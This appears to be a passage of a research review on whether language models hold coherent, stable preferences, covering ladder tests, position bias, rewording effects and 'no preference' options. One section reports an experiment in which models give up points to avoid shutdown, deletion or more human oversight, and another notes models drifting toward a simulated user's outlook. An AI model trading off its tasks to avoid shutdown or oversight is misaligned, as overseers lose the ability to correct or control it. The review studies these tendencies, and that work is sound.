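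Random answers clearly fail the test, but a program that always picks the outcome whose description comes first in the alphabet would pass. Its choices would contain no cycles and would not depend on the order of the options, and fitted utilities would predict its held-out choices almost perfectly. Yet nobody would say that it valued anything. Translating the descriptions would expose this program, because their alphabetical order would change, but it would not expose a program that picked the description with the more pleasant words. A good fit shows that the choices follow a consistent ordering of the outcomes, but other evidence is needed to show that the ordering reflects something like a value.

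Ajayi and her colleagues reasoned that a preference should respond to the reasons behind it. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved A to B. They took outcomes from the Center for AI Safety's list and had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write three worse and three better versions of each. They asked for changes in quality, such as a poor generator becoming an excellent one, rather than in quantity, such as one generator becoming five. Each outcome and its six variants formed a seven-step "ladder" with the original in the middle.

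A bad ladder would make a coherent model look incoherent, so the researchers audited 146 ladders with another model, GPT-5.5. For a ladder to pass, GPT-5.5 had to choose the better step in at least 95% of pairs and put all seven shuffled steps in the right order. The researchers also checked for steps that changed something besides the intended property. One hundred ladders remained. This last check was lenient, because the researchers kept every ladder with an inconclusive result, and at least 91 of the final 100 must have had one. The order of the steps is less doubtful, because the models under test agreed with it in about 97% of direct comparisons.

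### Seven steps against thirty statements

The main experiment compared each step with 30 fixed statements from the original list, again using forced choices with 20 trials per pair, ten in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, and each model has 3,000 such curves. Ajayi and colleagues call a curve strictly monotone if the win rate never falls from one step to the next.

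Here is a curve that passes, written as the number of wins out of 20:

2, 4, 7, 10, 13, 15, 18

And here is one that fails:

2, 4, 7, 10, 9, 15, 18

The fifth of the seven steps is better than the fourth but wins one fewer trial. This dip is the only cause of the failure. Both curves rise from 10% to 90% and show the same trend when plotted.

Across 16 configurations (some models ran both with and without reasoning before the answer), 59.5% of curves passed on average. The models had not ignored the steps, though. To check this, the researchers fitted the equation

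$$\Pr(\text{ladder statement wins}) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta(t-4) + \gamma_c\big)$$

to 80% of the data, where $t$ is the step, $\gamma_c$ allows for how hard comparison statement $c$ is to beat, and $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. They then predicted the remaining 20%. The predictions had an AUC of 0.918, which means that in about 92% of cases the equation gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen win than to a randomly chosen loss. After they shuffled the step labels, the AUC was still 0.664, because some comparison statements are simply harder to beat than others. The difference between 0.664 and 0.918 is what the steps contribute.

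So models choose better outcomes more often, but not at every step. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are, but that is a large conclusion to draw from the 59.5% figure, and it depends on the metric.

### Flat curves and small dips

The rule only forbids the curve from falling, so a flat curve passes. It should pass if the comparison statement is an asteroid impact, because a coherent model would then pick the ladder statement every time, at every step. But a curve can also be flat because the model's choices don't depend on the content of the statements. A program that always prints "A" would choose the ladder statement in ten of the twenty trials at every step and score 100%. A program that tosses a coin would score about 0.2%. Position bias, which makes choices uninformative, can therefore produce a perfect coherence score.

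The results suggest that flatness matters in practice. The table shows the strict score alongside the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Reasoning | Never falls | Significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | on | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | off | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | on | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | off | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | on | 58.6% | 66.3% |
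| GPT-5.4 | off | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | on | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | off | 25.3% | 86.1% |

Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the best strict score of all 16 configurations but also the lowest share of significant rises. Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curves as notably flat. Nano without reasoning responds to the steps more often than Opus does, but it also dips far more often.

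The metric also penalises noise heavily. Suppose a model's true win rates at two neighbouring steps are 50% and 55%, and its answers are independent. With twenty trials at each step, the step with the higher true rate will win fewer trials about 32% of the time, and each curve has six neighbouring pairs where this kind of reversal can occur. Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, which should make repeated answers nearly identical and leave less of this noise. But the twenty trials then amount to little more than two observations, one for each order. Each step also has only one wording, so a dip might be caused by the wording rather than the step. Their appendix defines a resampling test for noise and a count of statistically significant reversals, but they don't report results for either. Those results would be more useful than the headline figure.

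The average should probably exclude one of the 16 configurations, GLM-4.5 Base, which scored 10.1%. This model lacks the later training that produces an assistant. The researchers measured its probabilities directly instead of counting answers, so exact ties would hardly ever occur and flat curves could not raise its score. Without it, the average is 62.8%.

Reasoning raised the strict score at every size of GPT-5.4, most of all in Nano, from 25.3% to 58.2%. Part of this may again be due to flatness, since the share of significant rises fell each time. Nano's AUC also rose, from 0.854 to 0.943, but its shuffled baseline rose from 0.615 to 0.679, so most of the gain did not come from the steps. GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score, however, dropped from 79.5% to 70.7% when it reasoned. Reasoning seems to remove many small reversals in the GPT-5.4 family, but it is less clear that it makes models' values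 more coherent.

Ajayi and colleagues also found that scores were lowest for religion and personal freedom and highest for life and species. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but the final set had only one ladder on religion, three on personal freedom and four on life and species.

### Trading points against shutdown

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested coherence by increasing a penalty instead of improving an outcome. A model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. The prompt tells it to maximise points. In five versions, the prompt adds that picking 3 will also bring something a model might want to avoid, such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, at an intensity from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, picking 2 brings free time. The researchers ran each version 50 times at each intensity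 on eight models, which gives 48 combinations of model and version.

A model that weighs points against the cost should pick 3 less often as the intensity rises. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so smoothly when the cost was a restriction on its capabilities. On the fitted curve, it picks 3 about 82% of the time at intensity 3 and 21% at intensity 7, and the rate falls below half just above intensity 5. The researchers classed only this combination, out of 48, as adaptive. Four others showed a clean threshold, seventeen showed a weak trade-off and twenty-six showed no trade-off. The researchers conclude that current models lack unified preferences.

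Much of that conclusion depends on how the study defines its categories. Claude Opus 4.1 took the 3 points regardless of shutdown or reduced computing power, which the study counts as no trade-off. But the prompt had told it to maximise points, and always doing so is perfectly consistent. Ajayi and colleagues' test would have passed the same unchanging response. More strangely, the study classes Claude Sonnet 4.5's response to capability restrictions as "weak", although it swung by the full 100 percentage points. The researchers called a curve coherent only if it moved in one direction throughout, so small reversals again decided the result.

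GPT-4o's response to shutdown is the most telling result against a real trade-off. Its choices depended on intensity to a statistically significant degree, but even at intensity 0, where the prompt contains no threat of shutdown, its fitted probability of picking 3 is only about 10%. Mikaelson and colleagues included intensity 0 to test whether models were responding to the stated consequence or merely to the words, and GPT-4o seems to have responded mostly to the words.

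### Does coherence rise with capability?

Mazeika and colleagues say that fitting a utility function does show that a model has coherent preferences. Wang and colleagues agree, after testing 20 models on choices between tasks that the models then had to begin. On questions from Quora, more capable models tended to have fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The correlation between a general capability index and the rate of cycles was −0.67. More capable models also had stronger preferences.

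Position bias explains some of this, because Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the raw choices. When they excluded the models with the largest biases, the correlation on Quora questions fell only slightly, to −0.60, though the rank correlation was no longer significant. For professional tasks, the correlation shrank to −0.25 (p = 0.42), which is no evidence of a trend. The correlation for strength is more secure, because they calculated it from scores already adjusted for position.

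Ajayi and colleagues found no such rise. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%, about the same as the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. They suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent. Mikaelson and colleagues also found mixed results. GPT-5 responded to intensity in three of the six categories, down from all six for its predecessor GPT-4o, while Gemini 2.5 Pro responded in all six, up from none for its predecessor.

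These results conflict less than they appear to. Mazeika and colleagues compared models ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, and a trend across that range can easily fail to show up among three sizes of one recent family. The two groups also tested different properties. Weak stochastic transitivity only rules out cycles. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires that a model which usually picks A over B and B over C pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Suppose a model usually picks step 5 over step 4, but picks step 4 over some statement 90% of the time and step 5 over the same statement only 80% of the time. There is no cycle, since the model favours both steps over the statement. But the curve dips between steps 4 and 5, which counts as a failure on the ladder test.

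Even a chooser that follows the Thurstonian model exactly can fail in this way. In the earlier example, $x$ beat $y$ 92% of the time, with means 1 apart and standard deviations of 0.5. If $x$ improves so that the gap is 1.2, but its standard deviation grows to 1.5, it beats $y$ only 78% of the time. A fall in cycles with scale and an uneven set of ladder scores can therefore both be real. Checking this would require running both tests on the same models, and so far the two studies have only one in common, Llama 3.1 8B.

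## Do expressed preferences survive changes of wording and format?

The orderly rankings in the previous section came from forced choices between two outcomes, and other kinds of question might not produce the same order. Researchers were already divided about this in 2024. According to the literature review in *MillStone* (2025), Paul Röttger and others found that models' answers were highly sensitive to small rewordings and to whether a model had to pick from a list. Jared Moore and others found that large models gave consistent value judgements across paraphrases, languages and types of question, and were sometimes more consistent than people. Khan and colleagues note that Grgur Kovač's group had already reported that different ways of inducing a cultural perspective gave inconsistent results across tasks and models.

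Later work suggests that Röttger and Moore were both right. Whether a preference survives depends on what the researcher changes and how strong the preference was to begin with.

### Reversing a survey scale

Khan and colleagues reversed the answer scale of their 180 survey questions and varied whether the five models had to answer with a number or with the full text of the option. All five changed their answers by more than chance would explain. The shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

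The reported effect of 0.114 understates how far the answers shifted. Each question appeared in both versions, so the two groups of answers should be equal in size. In that case, the effect corresponds to a shift of 0.228, or about two-thirds of a step on a four-point scale. Individual answers may have shifted further, because upward and downward shifts cancel in an average over many questions.

The experiment can't separate the effect of an option's position from the effect of its number, though, because reversing the scale moves "very important" from first place to last and also changes its number from 1 to 4. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) varied order and labels separately in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*. They gave 206 questions from the World Values Survey to open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the answers changed with the order of the options, their labels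 and the style of the prompt. Larger models gave more stable answers. Averaging over three prompt styles did not remove the effect of order.

Some of the instability came from how answers were scored. Language models treat "A" with a space before it as a different token from "A" without one. When Shen and colleagues measured the probability of the wrong version, more than half of a model's answers could change.

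The order of the answer options can also reverse a study's conclusion. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of opinionated text and measured how much the models came to agree with those opinions. In most cases, reversing the order of the options also reversed the direction of the effect. Three ordinary instruction-tuned models depended on option order too, so the special training was not the cause.

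### Six hundred pairs of cover letters

Khan and colleagues varied four things in the cover-letter test: whether the models rated two letters against each other or each letter alone, whether the scale had four, five or six points, whether the models acted as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and whether they gave reasons. The table shows the reported effect of each change on each cultural dimension. An asterisk marks effects statistically significant at the 5% level.

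| Dimension | Joint or separate | Scale length | Role | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043* | 0.338* | 0.298 |

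Asking for reasons had the largest reported effect, 0.770 on long-term orientation. Power distance barely changed, and only scale length had a significant effect on it, which was small. Fourteen of the 24 effects were significant, while chance alone would produce only about one.

The ratings did change, then. Whether the preferences changed is less clear, because several of the "non-semantic" changes altered more than the format.

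The response scale is the clearest case. "Very likely" is the top answer on the four- and five-point scales, but on the six-point scale it comes fifth, below "extremely likely". Suppose a model answers that it would be "very likely" to select every candidate, whichever scale it is given. Converted to a range from 0 to 1, its ratings are 1, 1 and 0.8, even though its opinion hasn't changed. For changes with three versions, Khan and colleagues report the weighted standard deviation of the averages, $\sqrt{\sum w_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}$, which is 0.094 here if the three groups are equal in size. All six scale effects in the table are smaller than that, so the labels alone could have produced them.

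The role prompts also differ in more than the role. The hiring manager works for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", and the other two prompts have no similar phrase. This wording might well make letters with a long-term outlook more attractive, and the role had its largest effect on long-term orientation.

The prompt that requested reasons included an instruction to explain the rating before giving it, but the answer template below that instruction put the rating first. A model that followed the template therefore chose its number before writing any reasons. The experiment shows that this longer prompt changed the ratings, but not that reasoning caused the change.

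### What the effect sizes can support

The formula for comparing two formats weights each group's average by its share of the ratings, so groups of unequal size produce an apparent effect even when their averages are identical. If three-quarters of the ratings came with reasons, one-quarter came without, and both groups averaged 0.6, the formula would give 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30, even though asking for reasons made no difference.

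Unequal groups would explain why, in the last column, 0.298 is not significant but the smaller 0.283 is significant at the 0.1% level. They might also explain the 0.770, since the formula can't give more than 0.5 when groups are equal and ratings run from 0 to 1. Alternatively, the ratings may have run from −1 to 1, in which case equal groups would have averages 1.54 apart on a scale 2 wide, an almost complete reversal of preference. Khan and colleagues do not say which applies, so the 0.770 is poor evidence of how far preferences moved.

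The permutation test largely avoids this problem because it shuffles the ratings between formats without changing the group sizes, so the shuffled data contain the same built-in 0.30 as the real data. If the real effect still exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, the ratings must have depended on the format. The fourteen significant results are therefore still evidence that something in the prompt changed the average rating.

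The other ten are harder to interpret. When the groups are unequal in size, a real shift can reduce the effect. If the larger group in the example averaged 0.5 and the smaller one 0.9, the formula would give 0.15, well below the 0.30 expected by chance, and the shift would go undetected. Khan and colleagues also pooled the five models, so opposite shifts in two models could cancel out. The results therefore don't show that preferences about power distance are stable.

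The survey test is better evidence against stability than the cover letters, since reversing a scale really does leave the question alone.

### Rewording the question or changing the task

Newer models usually give the same answer when a question is simply reworded. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten moral scenarios in two equivalent wordings each. Every model gave the same verdict for both wordings in at least nine of the ten scenarios. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and many are close to textbook cases such as the runaway trolley, so the models may have memorised the usual answers.

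Everyday disputes are a harder test. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models from 2024 and 2025 assigned fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote the posts in ways meant to preserve the conflict.

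Small edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider this within the noise, because a model's verdict varied across three runs of the same prompt in 8.3% of cases. But the 8.3% includes every case where any one of the three runs differed. A single new run would differ from the majority less often, so the edits probably had an effect of their own, though a small one.

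Changing the point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, and third-person narration was the more disruptive version. Some of these flips may be reasonable, since a reader might discount a story told by one of the people involved more than a neutral account. The rewriting also removed the forum's own vocabulary, so the change in point of view may not explain all of the flips.

Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) changed 22.5%. Neither change adds any facts about the dispute. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 24.3% because they come from a smaller sample with equal numbers of each verdict. In the full set, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable. When models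 were given no instructions to judge, the share of verdicts blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth of the responses contained no verdict.

Reasoning did not make the answers stable. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran four reasoning models through the same changes of instructions, 19.4% of verdicts flipped. Madur found that switching reasoning on changed only 1 to 9% of verdicts across 100 scenarios. But a model's verdict also varied between identical runs on up to 7 scenarios, and some models did very little extra reasoning (Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 tokens, or pieces of text).

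The answer format also affects choices between tasks. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each chose between pairs of tasks from a set of twelve, which ranged from writing a guide to building a cheap water filter to designing a lethal virus. Each comparison had five wordings. The models could decline both tasks when answering in free text, but had to pick one in a structured format. The format never changed whether a model preferred a task to "do nothing", but it sometimes substantially changed the strength of the preference. In free text, both models often refused to choose between two tasks they disfavoured, which left the ratings of those tasks uncertain.

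*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct comparison of rewording with a change of task. The study collected over 1.2 million choices from five models. In one experiment, a model chose which of two countries had, for example, better "vibes" or more democracy, either with no context or while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the writing task significantly changed the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%). Chance alone would give about 5%, so temperature had no visible effect and paraphrasing had little.

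Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, was the most sensitive to the writing task, with 33 significant comparisons out of 60. This doesn't fit the idea that better models have firmer preferences. A capable model may be better at noticing what kind of text it is supposed to write. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate a change in the model's own preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. That distinction matters a great deal for claims about what the model values, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what will appear in the school essay.

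### Stable rankings, unstable pairs

A model's overall ranking can stay stable even when many of its individual choices change. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve. Each model compared all 496 pairs of 32 qualities, such as honesty and pride, in both orders and under eight versions of the question. The versions varied whether improving one quality would reduce the other, whether the update was for the model or for another AI assistant, and whether the model or its developers should choose.

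Only 26 of 384 comparisons between versions showed a significant shift, and 16 of those came from making the update for another assistant instead of the model itself. Gemma 4 31B, for example, chose "satisfaction with what it is" in 8% of match-ups for itself and 42% for the other assistant. That isn't obviously instability, since one can want different things for oneself and for somebody else.

Yet in Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, nearly half of the decisive pairs flipped when the two options swapped places. Yazan counted each conflicting pair as a tie, which protects the ranking from position bias but hides how often individual choices changed. Each quality had 31 match-ups, and the significant shifts Yazan reports were all larger than 11 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed smaller ones.

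*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared models' self-reported values with the values behind their decisions in everyday scenarios. Different wordings moderately affected the self-reports, but the decisions were highly stable. Averaging may also explain this stability, because the paper measured how much each value's overall score varied, and an overall score can stay the same while individual decisions change in both directions.

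By contrast, *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana, 2026) turned models' moral answers into logical statements and found contradictions, at a rate of 78% in the most extreme case.

The available evidence on Anthropic's newer models is less detailed. *fable and mythos model welfare*, a commentary on the company's own tests, describes Claude Mythos 5's interview answers as reasonably robust to framing, though less so than Claude Opus 4.8's.

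### Longer answers and longer conversations

Most of these experiments elicit a letter, a number or a short verdict, but people often ask models for several paragraphs. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short and long answers using 1,360 everyday dilemmas and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For short answers, they inferred a model's values from the action it chose. In one dilemma, saying that Emma should disclose her illness counted for honesty and against privacy. For long answers, they told the model to list 5, 10 or 20 arguments with the most important values first, and recorded how early each value appeared.

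The values inferred from the models' choices correlated only weakly with those inferred from the order of arguments in their longer answers. Answer length may not be the main reason, because the researchers changed the method of measurement as well as the length. They also tracked 301 values, many of which must have appeared rarely. Comparing long answers with one another is fairer because the method stays the same. Lists of 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than either did with lists of 5, and agreement was higher on everyday dilemmas than on public issues such as crime. It is unclear whether today's much larger models show the same gap.

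The content of a long conversation affects a model's stated views more than the length does. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views, gave them a task, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated views. It changed 13.5% of its answers to political questions after reading long political texts, and only 1.7% after researching political topics on the web.

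The last figure limits how much of the reading effect can be random variation in GPT-5's answers. The 54.7% does not count as instability in the sense used here, because a debate supplies arguments and a reasonable person may change their mind on hearing them. The researchers had also chosen safety questions on which the models disagreed, and views on such questions are probably easier to change. Mazeika and colleagues isolated the effect of length better by testing GPT-4o after long stretches of unrelated software work, and its utilities barely changed.

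Conversations can weaken a preference even without debate. In *Model vs. User* (2026), models with no special instructions expressed a value strongly in their first reply and more mildly later, as they moved towards the simulated user's outlook. Values that a researcher assigns also fade. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) set a model's attitude to benevolence in the first message and then asked 100 questions. The answers drifted towards neutral whether the assigned attitude was strongly for or strongly against benevolence.

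Assigned characters seem more stable in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), where only 1.9% of GPT-4o's simulated people and 6.4% of Gemma-4-E4B's changed their value position. But the researchers compared each character's first two conversations with its full history, which includes those two, so a late change would have to be large to show up.

### Close calls and clear preferences

The strength of a preference explains much of this pattern. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of their dilemmas fifteen times without any changes and measured how widely the verdicts spread, from 0 when all fifteen agreed to 1 when they were evenly divided among the five possible answers. The predicted chance that a rewritten version would flip the verdict was 15 to 25% at a spread of 0.05 and 35 to 55% at a spread of 0.4, depending on the model. The logistic model of position bias predicts this, because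 the format's effect reverses a choice only if it is stronger than the preference.

Researchers can repeat the same prompt as an easy first check. If a model's answers vary, they will probably vary more when the format changes. Consistent answers don't show that a preference would survive a change of format, because a model that always picks the first option also gives the same answer every time.

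Trhlik and colleagues found the same division in utilities. They fitted a separate ranking of 50 outcomes for each writing task, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.96. Outcomes such as nuclear war stayed at the same end of the ranking whatever the model was writing. The order was less stable within narrower groups of outcomes. For outcomes about human life in different regions, the correlation between the two writing tasks that differed most averaged 0.71 across the five models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three tasks.

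The ratio between two outcomes' utilities was even less stable. For the median pair, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of that variation is noise, because the largest of five uncertain estimates would exceed the smallest even if the true ratio stayed the same. The ratio also differs from Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rate, which compares numbers of lives with equal utility, so one can't simply multiply or divide their ten-to-one figure by 2.47.

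A claim that a model prefers saving lives to receiving money is therefore likely to survive rewording, reordering and a change of writing task. A claim that it values one nationality's lives above another's is less likely to, because those outcomes are much closer together in the model's ranking, and the order of close outcomes is the most likely to change with the task.

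## What happens when a model may answer "no preference"?

When two outcomes are close in a model's ranking, the most accurate answer may be that neither is better, but a forced choice does not allow that answer. Some rankings have disappeared when researchers allowed a "no preference" answer, and people disagree about what this means.

### How a forced choice produces a ranking

A model may be indifferent between two options, need more information before it can choose, or object to the question. In a forced choice, it answers with a letter in all three cases, and the researcher records that letter as a preference.

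Complete indifference is the easiest case to handle. As Mazeika and colleagues argue, if a model is indifferent between two options, asking in both orders gives each option 50% of the votes, so the forced choice does not create a preference.

Few models will be perfectly balanced, though. Suppose a model has a 52% chance of picking Japan over Italy, whichever is listed first. With a large enough sample, Japan's fitted utility will be slightly higher, and a ranked list will place Japan above Italy just as it would if the model picked Japan 95% of the time.

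Uncertainty is harder to detect. A sensible person asked whether privacy or security should take priority might say that it depends on the case. A model that has to choose may answer for whatever case the wording suggests, and a different wording may suggest a different case. Objections can't be detected at all, because a model that would have declined the question has no way to do so.

### One life against one life

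Khan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o had seemed to value lives unequally because it couldn't give a neutral answer. They took the 11 countries from the exchange-rate study and, for every pair, asked GPT-4o to rate saving a person from one country (option A) against saving a person from the other (option B). One version used a four-point scale, and the other added "no preference" in the middle. GPT-4o rated each pair three times in each order, for a total of 330 ratings on each scale.

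On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries noticeably over others. On the five-point scale, it answered "no preference" every time, so all 11 countries scored 0.5 on a range from 0 to 1.

GPT-4o chose the midpoint every time. If it had had even a 1% chance of leaving the midpoint on each rating, the probability of it doing so at least once would have been about 96%. If it had used the neutral option only for weak preferences, it should still have expressed a few stronger ones, perhaps between Nigeria and the United States, which were at opposite ends of the original ranking.

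GPT-4o's forced answers probably did depend on which countries it was comparing. Position bias can't explain the four-point ranking, because each country came first in half of its 60 ratings. Random guessing is also unlikely. If GPT-4o had chosen randomly between the two "somewhat prefer" answers, a country's score would typically have been within about 0.02 of 0.5, a difference hardly visible on a chart running from 0 to 1.

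The experiment doesn't directly test the claim that GPT-4o would exchange ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings instead of refitting the exchange rates, as they acknowledge, and they always compared one life with one life. Their result still bears on the rate, because in the fitted curve, $U(N) = a\ln N + b$, the utility of saving one person is $b$. If "no preference" is accurate, $b$ is the same for every country, and the exchange rate between countries with the same slope $a$ is one to one.

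Khan and colleagues attribute the forced ranking to the format rather than to a deep bias. But if the format largely produces a model's answers, then "no preference" is also a product of the format. The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the format, but not which format is closer to the truth.

### Sixteen values and three thousand dilemmas

Mahajan and colleagues tested neutral answers much more widely, on 24 models. They compared each model's abstract priorities among 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care, with its decisions in 3,000 detailed dilemmas. In the abstract questions, models could choose either of two values, call them equal, or say "it depends". Every pair appeared in both orders and in five wordings, for 1,200 questions per model.

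Models chose a neutral answer for 48.2% to 100% of these questions. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered that it depends. In the dilemmas, Llama models usually still chose an action when they could abstain, while versions of Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model almost always abstained.

The researchers then ranked the values in two ways, ignoring neutral answers in both. The abstract ranking used the share of decisive comparisons that each value won. For the dilemmas, another language model had identified which values supported each action. When a model chose an action, the values supporting it won and those supporting the other action lost, and the researchers calculated Elo ratings from these results.

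The table shows how well the two rankings agreed. The last column shows whether agreement was higher in more capable models, using the rank correlation across the 16 models between agreement and score on a general capability index.

| Neutral answers allowed in | Agreement between the rankings | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Varied widely between models | −0.20 |
| Abstract questions only | Markedly higher | 0.58 |
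| Both | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

Llama 3.1 405B's correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when it could give neutral answers to the abstract questions. The correlation between two random orderings of 16 values is typically about 0.26 away from zero, so 0.2 is hardly evidence of any agreement, while 0.7 is strong evidence. The evidence for a link with capability is weaker. The correlation of 0.58 is statistically significant, but an ordinary correlation on the same data is 0.42 and is not significant.

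Neutral answers improved agreement in one place and eliminated it in the other because they left different numbers of decisive answers. In the abstract questions, a model could set aside comparisons it had no firm view on, where the wording might otherwise have decided the answer. If it was neutral 60% of the time, 480 decisive answers were left, with each value appearing in 60 of them. These were probably the firmer preferences, and the forced decisions in the dilemmas still supplied thousands of wins and losses to compare them with.

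When models could also abstain in the dilemmas, many rarely chose an action. At a neutrality rate of 98%, only 60 of the 3,000 dilemmas would be left for ranking all 16 values. Those 60 would also be unusual, perhaps because their details made one action obviously right whatever the model's general priorities. A correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence about whether a model acts on its stated values, and the slightly negative correlations may be due to chance.

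So a model's stated preference seems to predict its forced decisions better when the model could have answered "it depends" than when it had to choose. The experiment doesn't show how models decide dilemmas between values they had called equal, because the researchers removed the neutral answers before ranking. If those decisions consistently favoured one value, the neutral answers would have hidden a preference.

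Mahajan and colleagues also tried to improve the agreement by putting each model's own abstract ranking in the system prompt and telling it always to follow the higher-ranked value. A few small models, including Ministral-3B, improved modestly, but many did worse, including the Claude models, which did so consistently. The researchers suspect that the list interfered with the models' existing habits. Another possible reason is that the ranking came only from decisive answers, so the prompt imposed a strict order even on values the model had declined to rank. Earlier work by Andy Liu and others, which Mahajan and colleagues cite, improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

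### Removing the options altogether

A scale with a neutral midpoint still limits a model to a few answers. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) compared closed surveys with less constrained questions, using the World Values Survey and Hofstede's cultural dimensions. Models showed stronger cultural alignment when they did not have to pick from a list, and reordering the list made their answers inconsistent.

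With more freedom, the models' answers resembled human cultures more closely, which makes it hard to argue that preferences vanish as soon as a model is free not to choose. But this resemblance doesn't show that the preferences are stable, because a model could match a culture well in one open-ended answer and badly in the next. An open-ended format may also change which values a model favours. According to Mahajan and colleagues, Liu's group found that models without binary options moved from "protective" values towards "personal" ones.

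### An artefact or a hidden tendency?

GPT-4o may value the lives equally and have invented a difference only because the four-point scale forced it to. Or it may tend to favour some countries but have learned in training to say "no preference" whenever it can. Mazeika and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since they treat GPT-4o's denials when asked directly as superficial.

*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, argues for forcing a choice between two options because developers train models to avoid value judgements, which makes them hedge on open questions. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), models could favour themselves, favour others or take a balanced option, and every model chose "balanced" 100% of the time. The researchers removed the balanced option because it left nothing to measure.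 But a balanced choice can be a real preference. Someone who splits $10 evenly has made a choice, and removing the even split would make that person look either selfish or self-sacrificing.

The best recent evidence for hidden tendencies comes from tests of social bias. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested models on the same material in two ways. In a simplified example, a school needs a maths teacher, and the model either chooses between Mary and James or says whether the school should hire Mary. Across ten models, direct comparisons revealed much stronger preferences than separate questions did. On one test about desirable opportunities, Llama 3.1 70B chose the woman over the man nearly nine times in ten, but showed almost no preference when asked about each separately. Two of the Qwen models showed almost no such effect on that test.

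Marcuzzi and colleagues then added a neutral option. Models gave fewer definite answers, but those answers were still heavily skewed. Models that claimed to be choosing at random were skewed too. The researchers conclude that a high rate of neutral answers is a poor measure of fairness.

A neutral option can make a large practical difference even if the model's underlying tendency stays the same. Suppose a model splits 90 to 10 between two groups when it is forced to choose. With a neutral option, it abstains in 95 cases out of 100 and splits the other five in the same proportion. The favoured group's advantage then falls from 80 cases in 100 to four. When GPT-4o had a neutral option, it gave no definite answers about the 11 countries, so its answers favoured none of them.

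A consistent skew also isn't proof of a preference. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models played users with described tastes. In a typical test, the user liked or disliked risk and had no consistent leaning in colour, and the model chose between a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one. Changing only the attitude to risk should not have affected the choice of colour. But changes of this kind shifted the probabilities of an unrelated choice by more than 15 percentage points in 38 to 76% of the 477 test scenarios, depending on the model. Models could shift their choices even when they correctly reported that the user had no preference.

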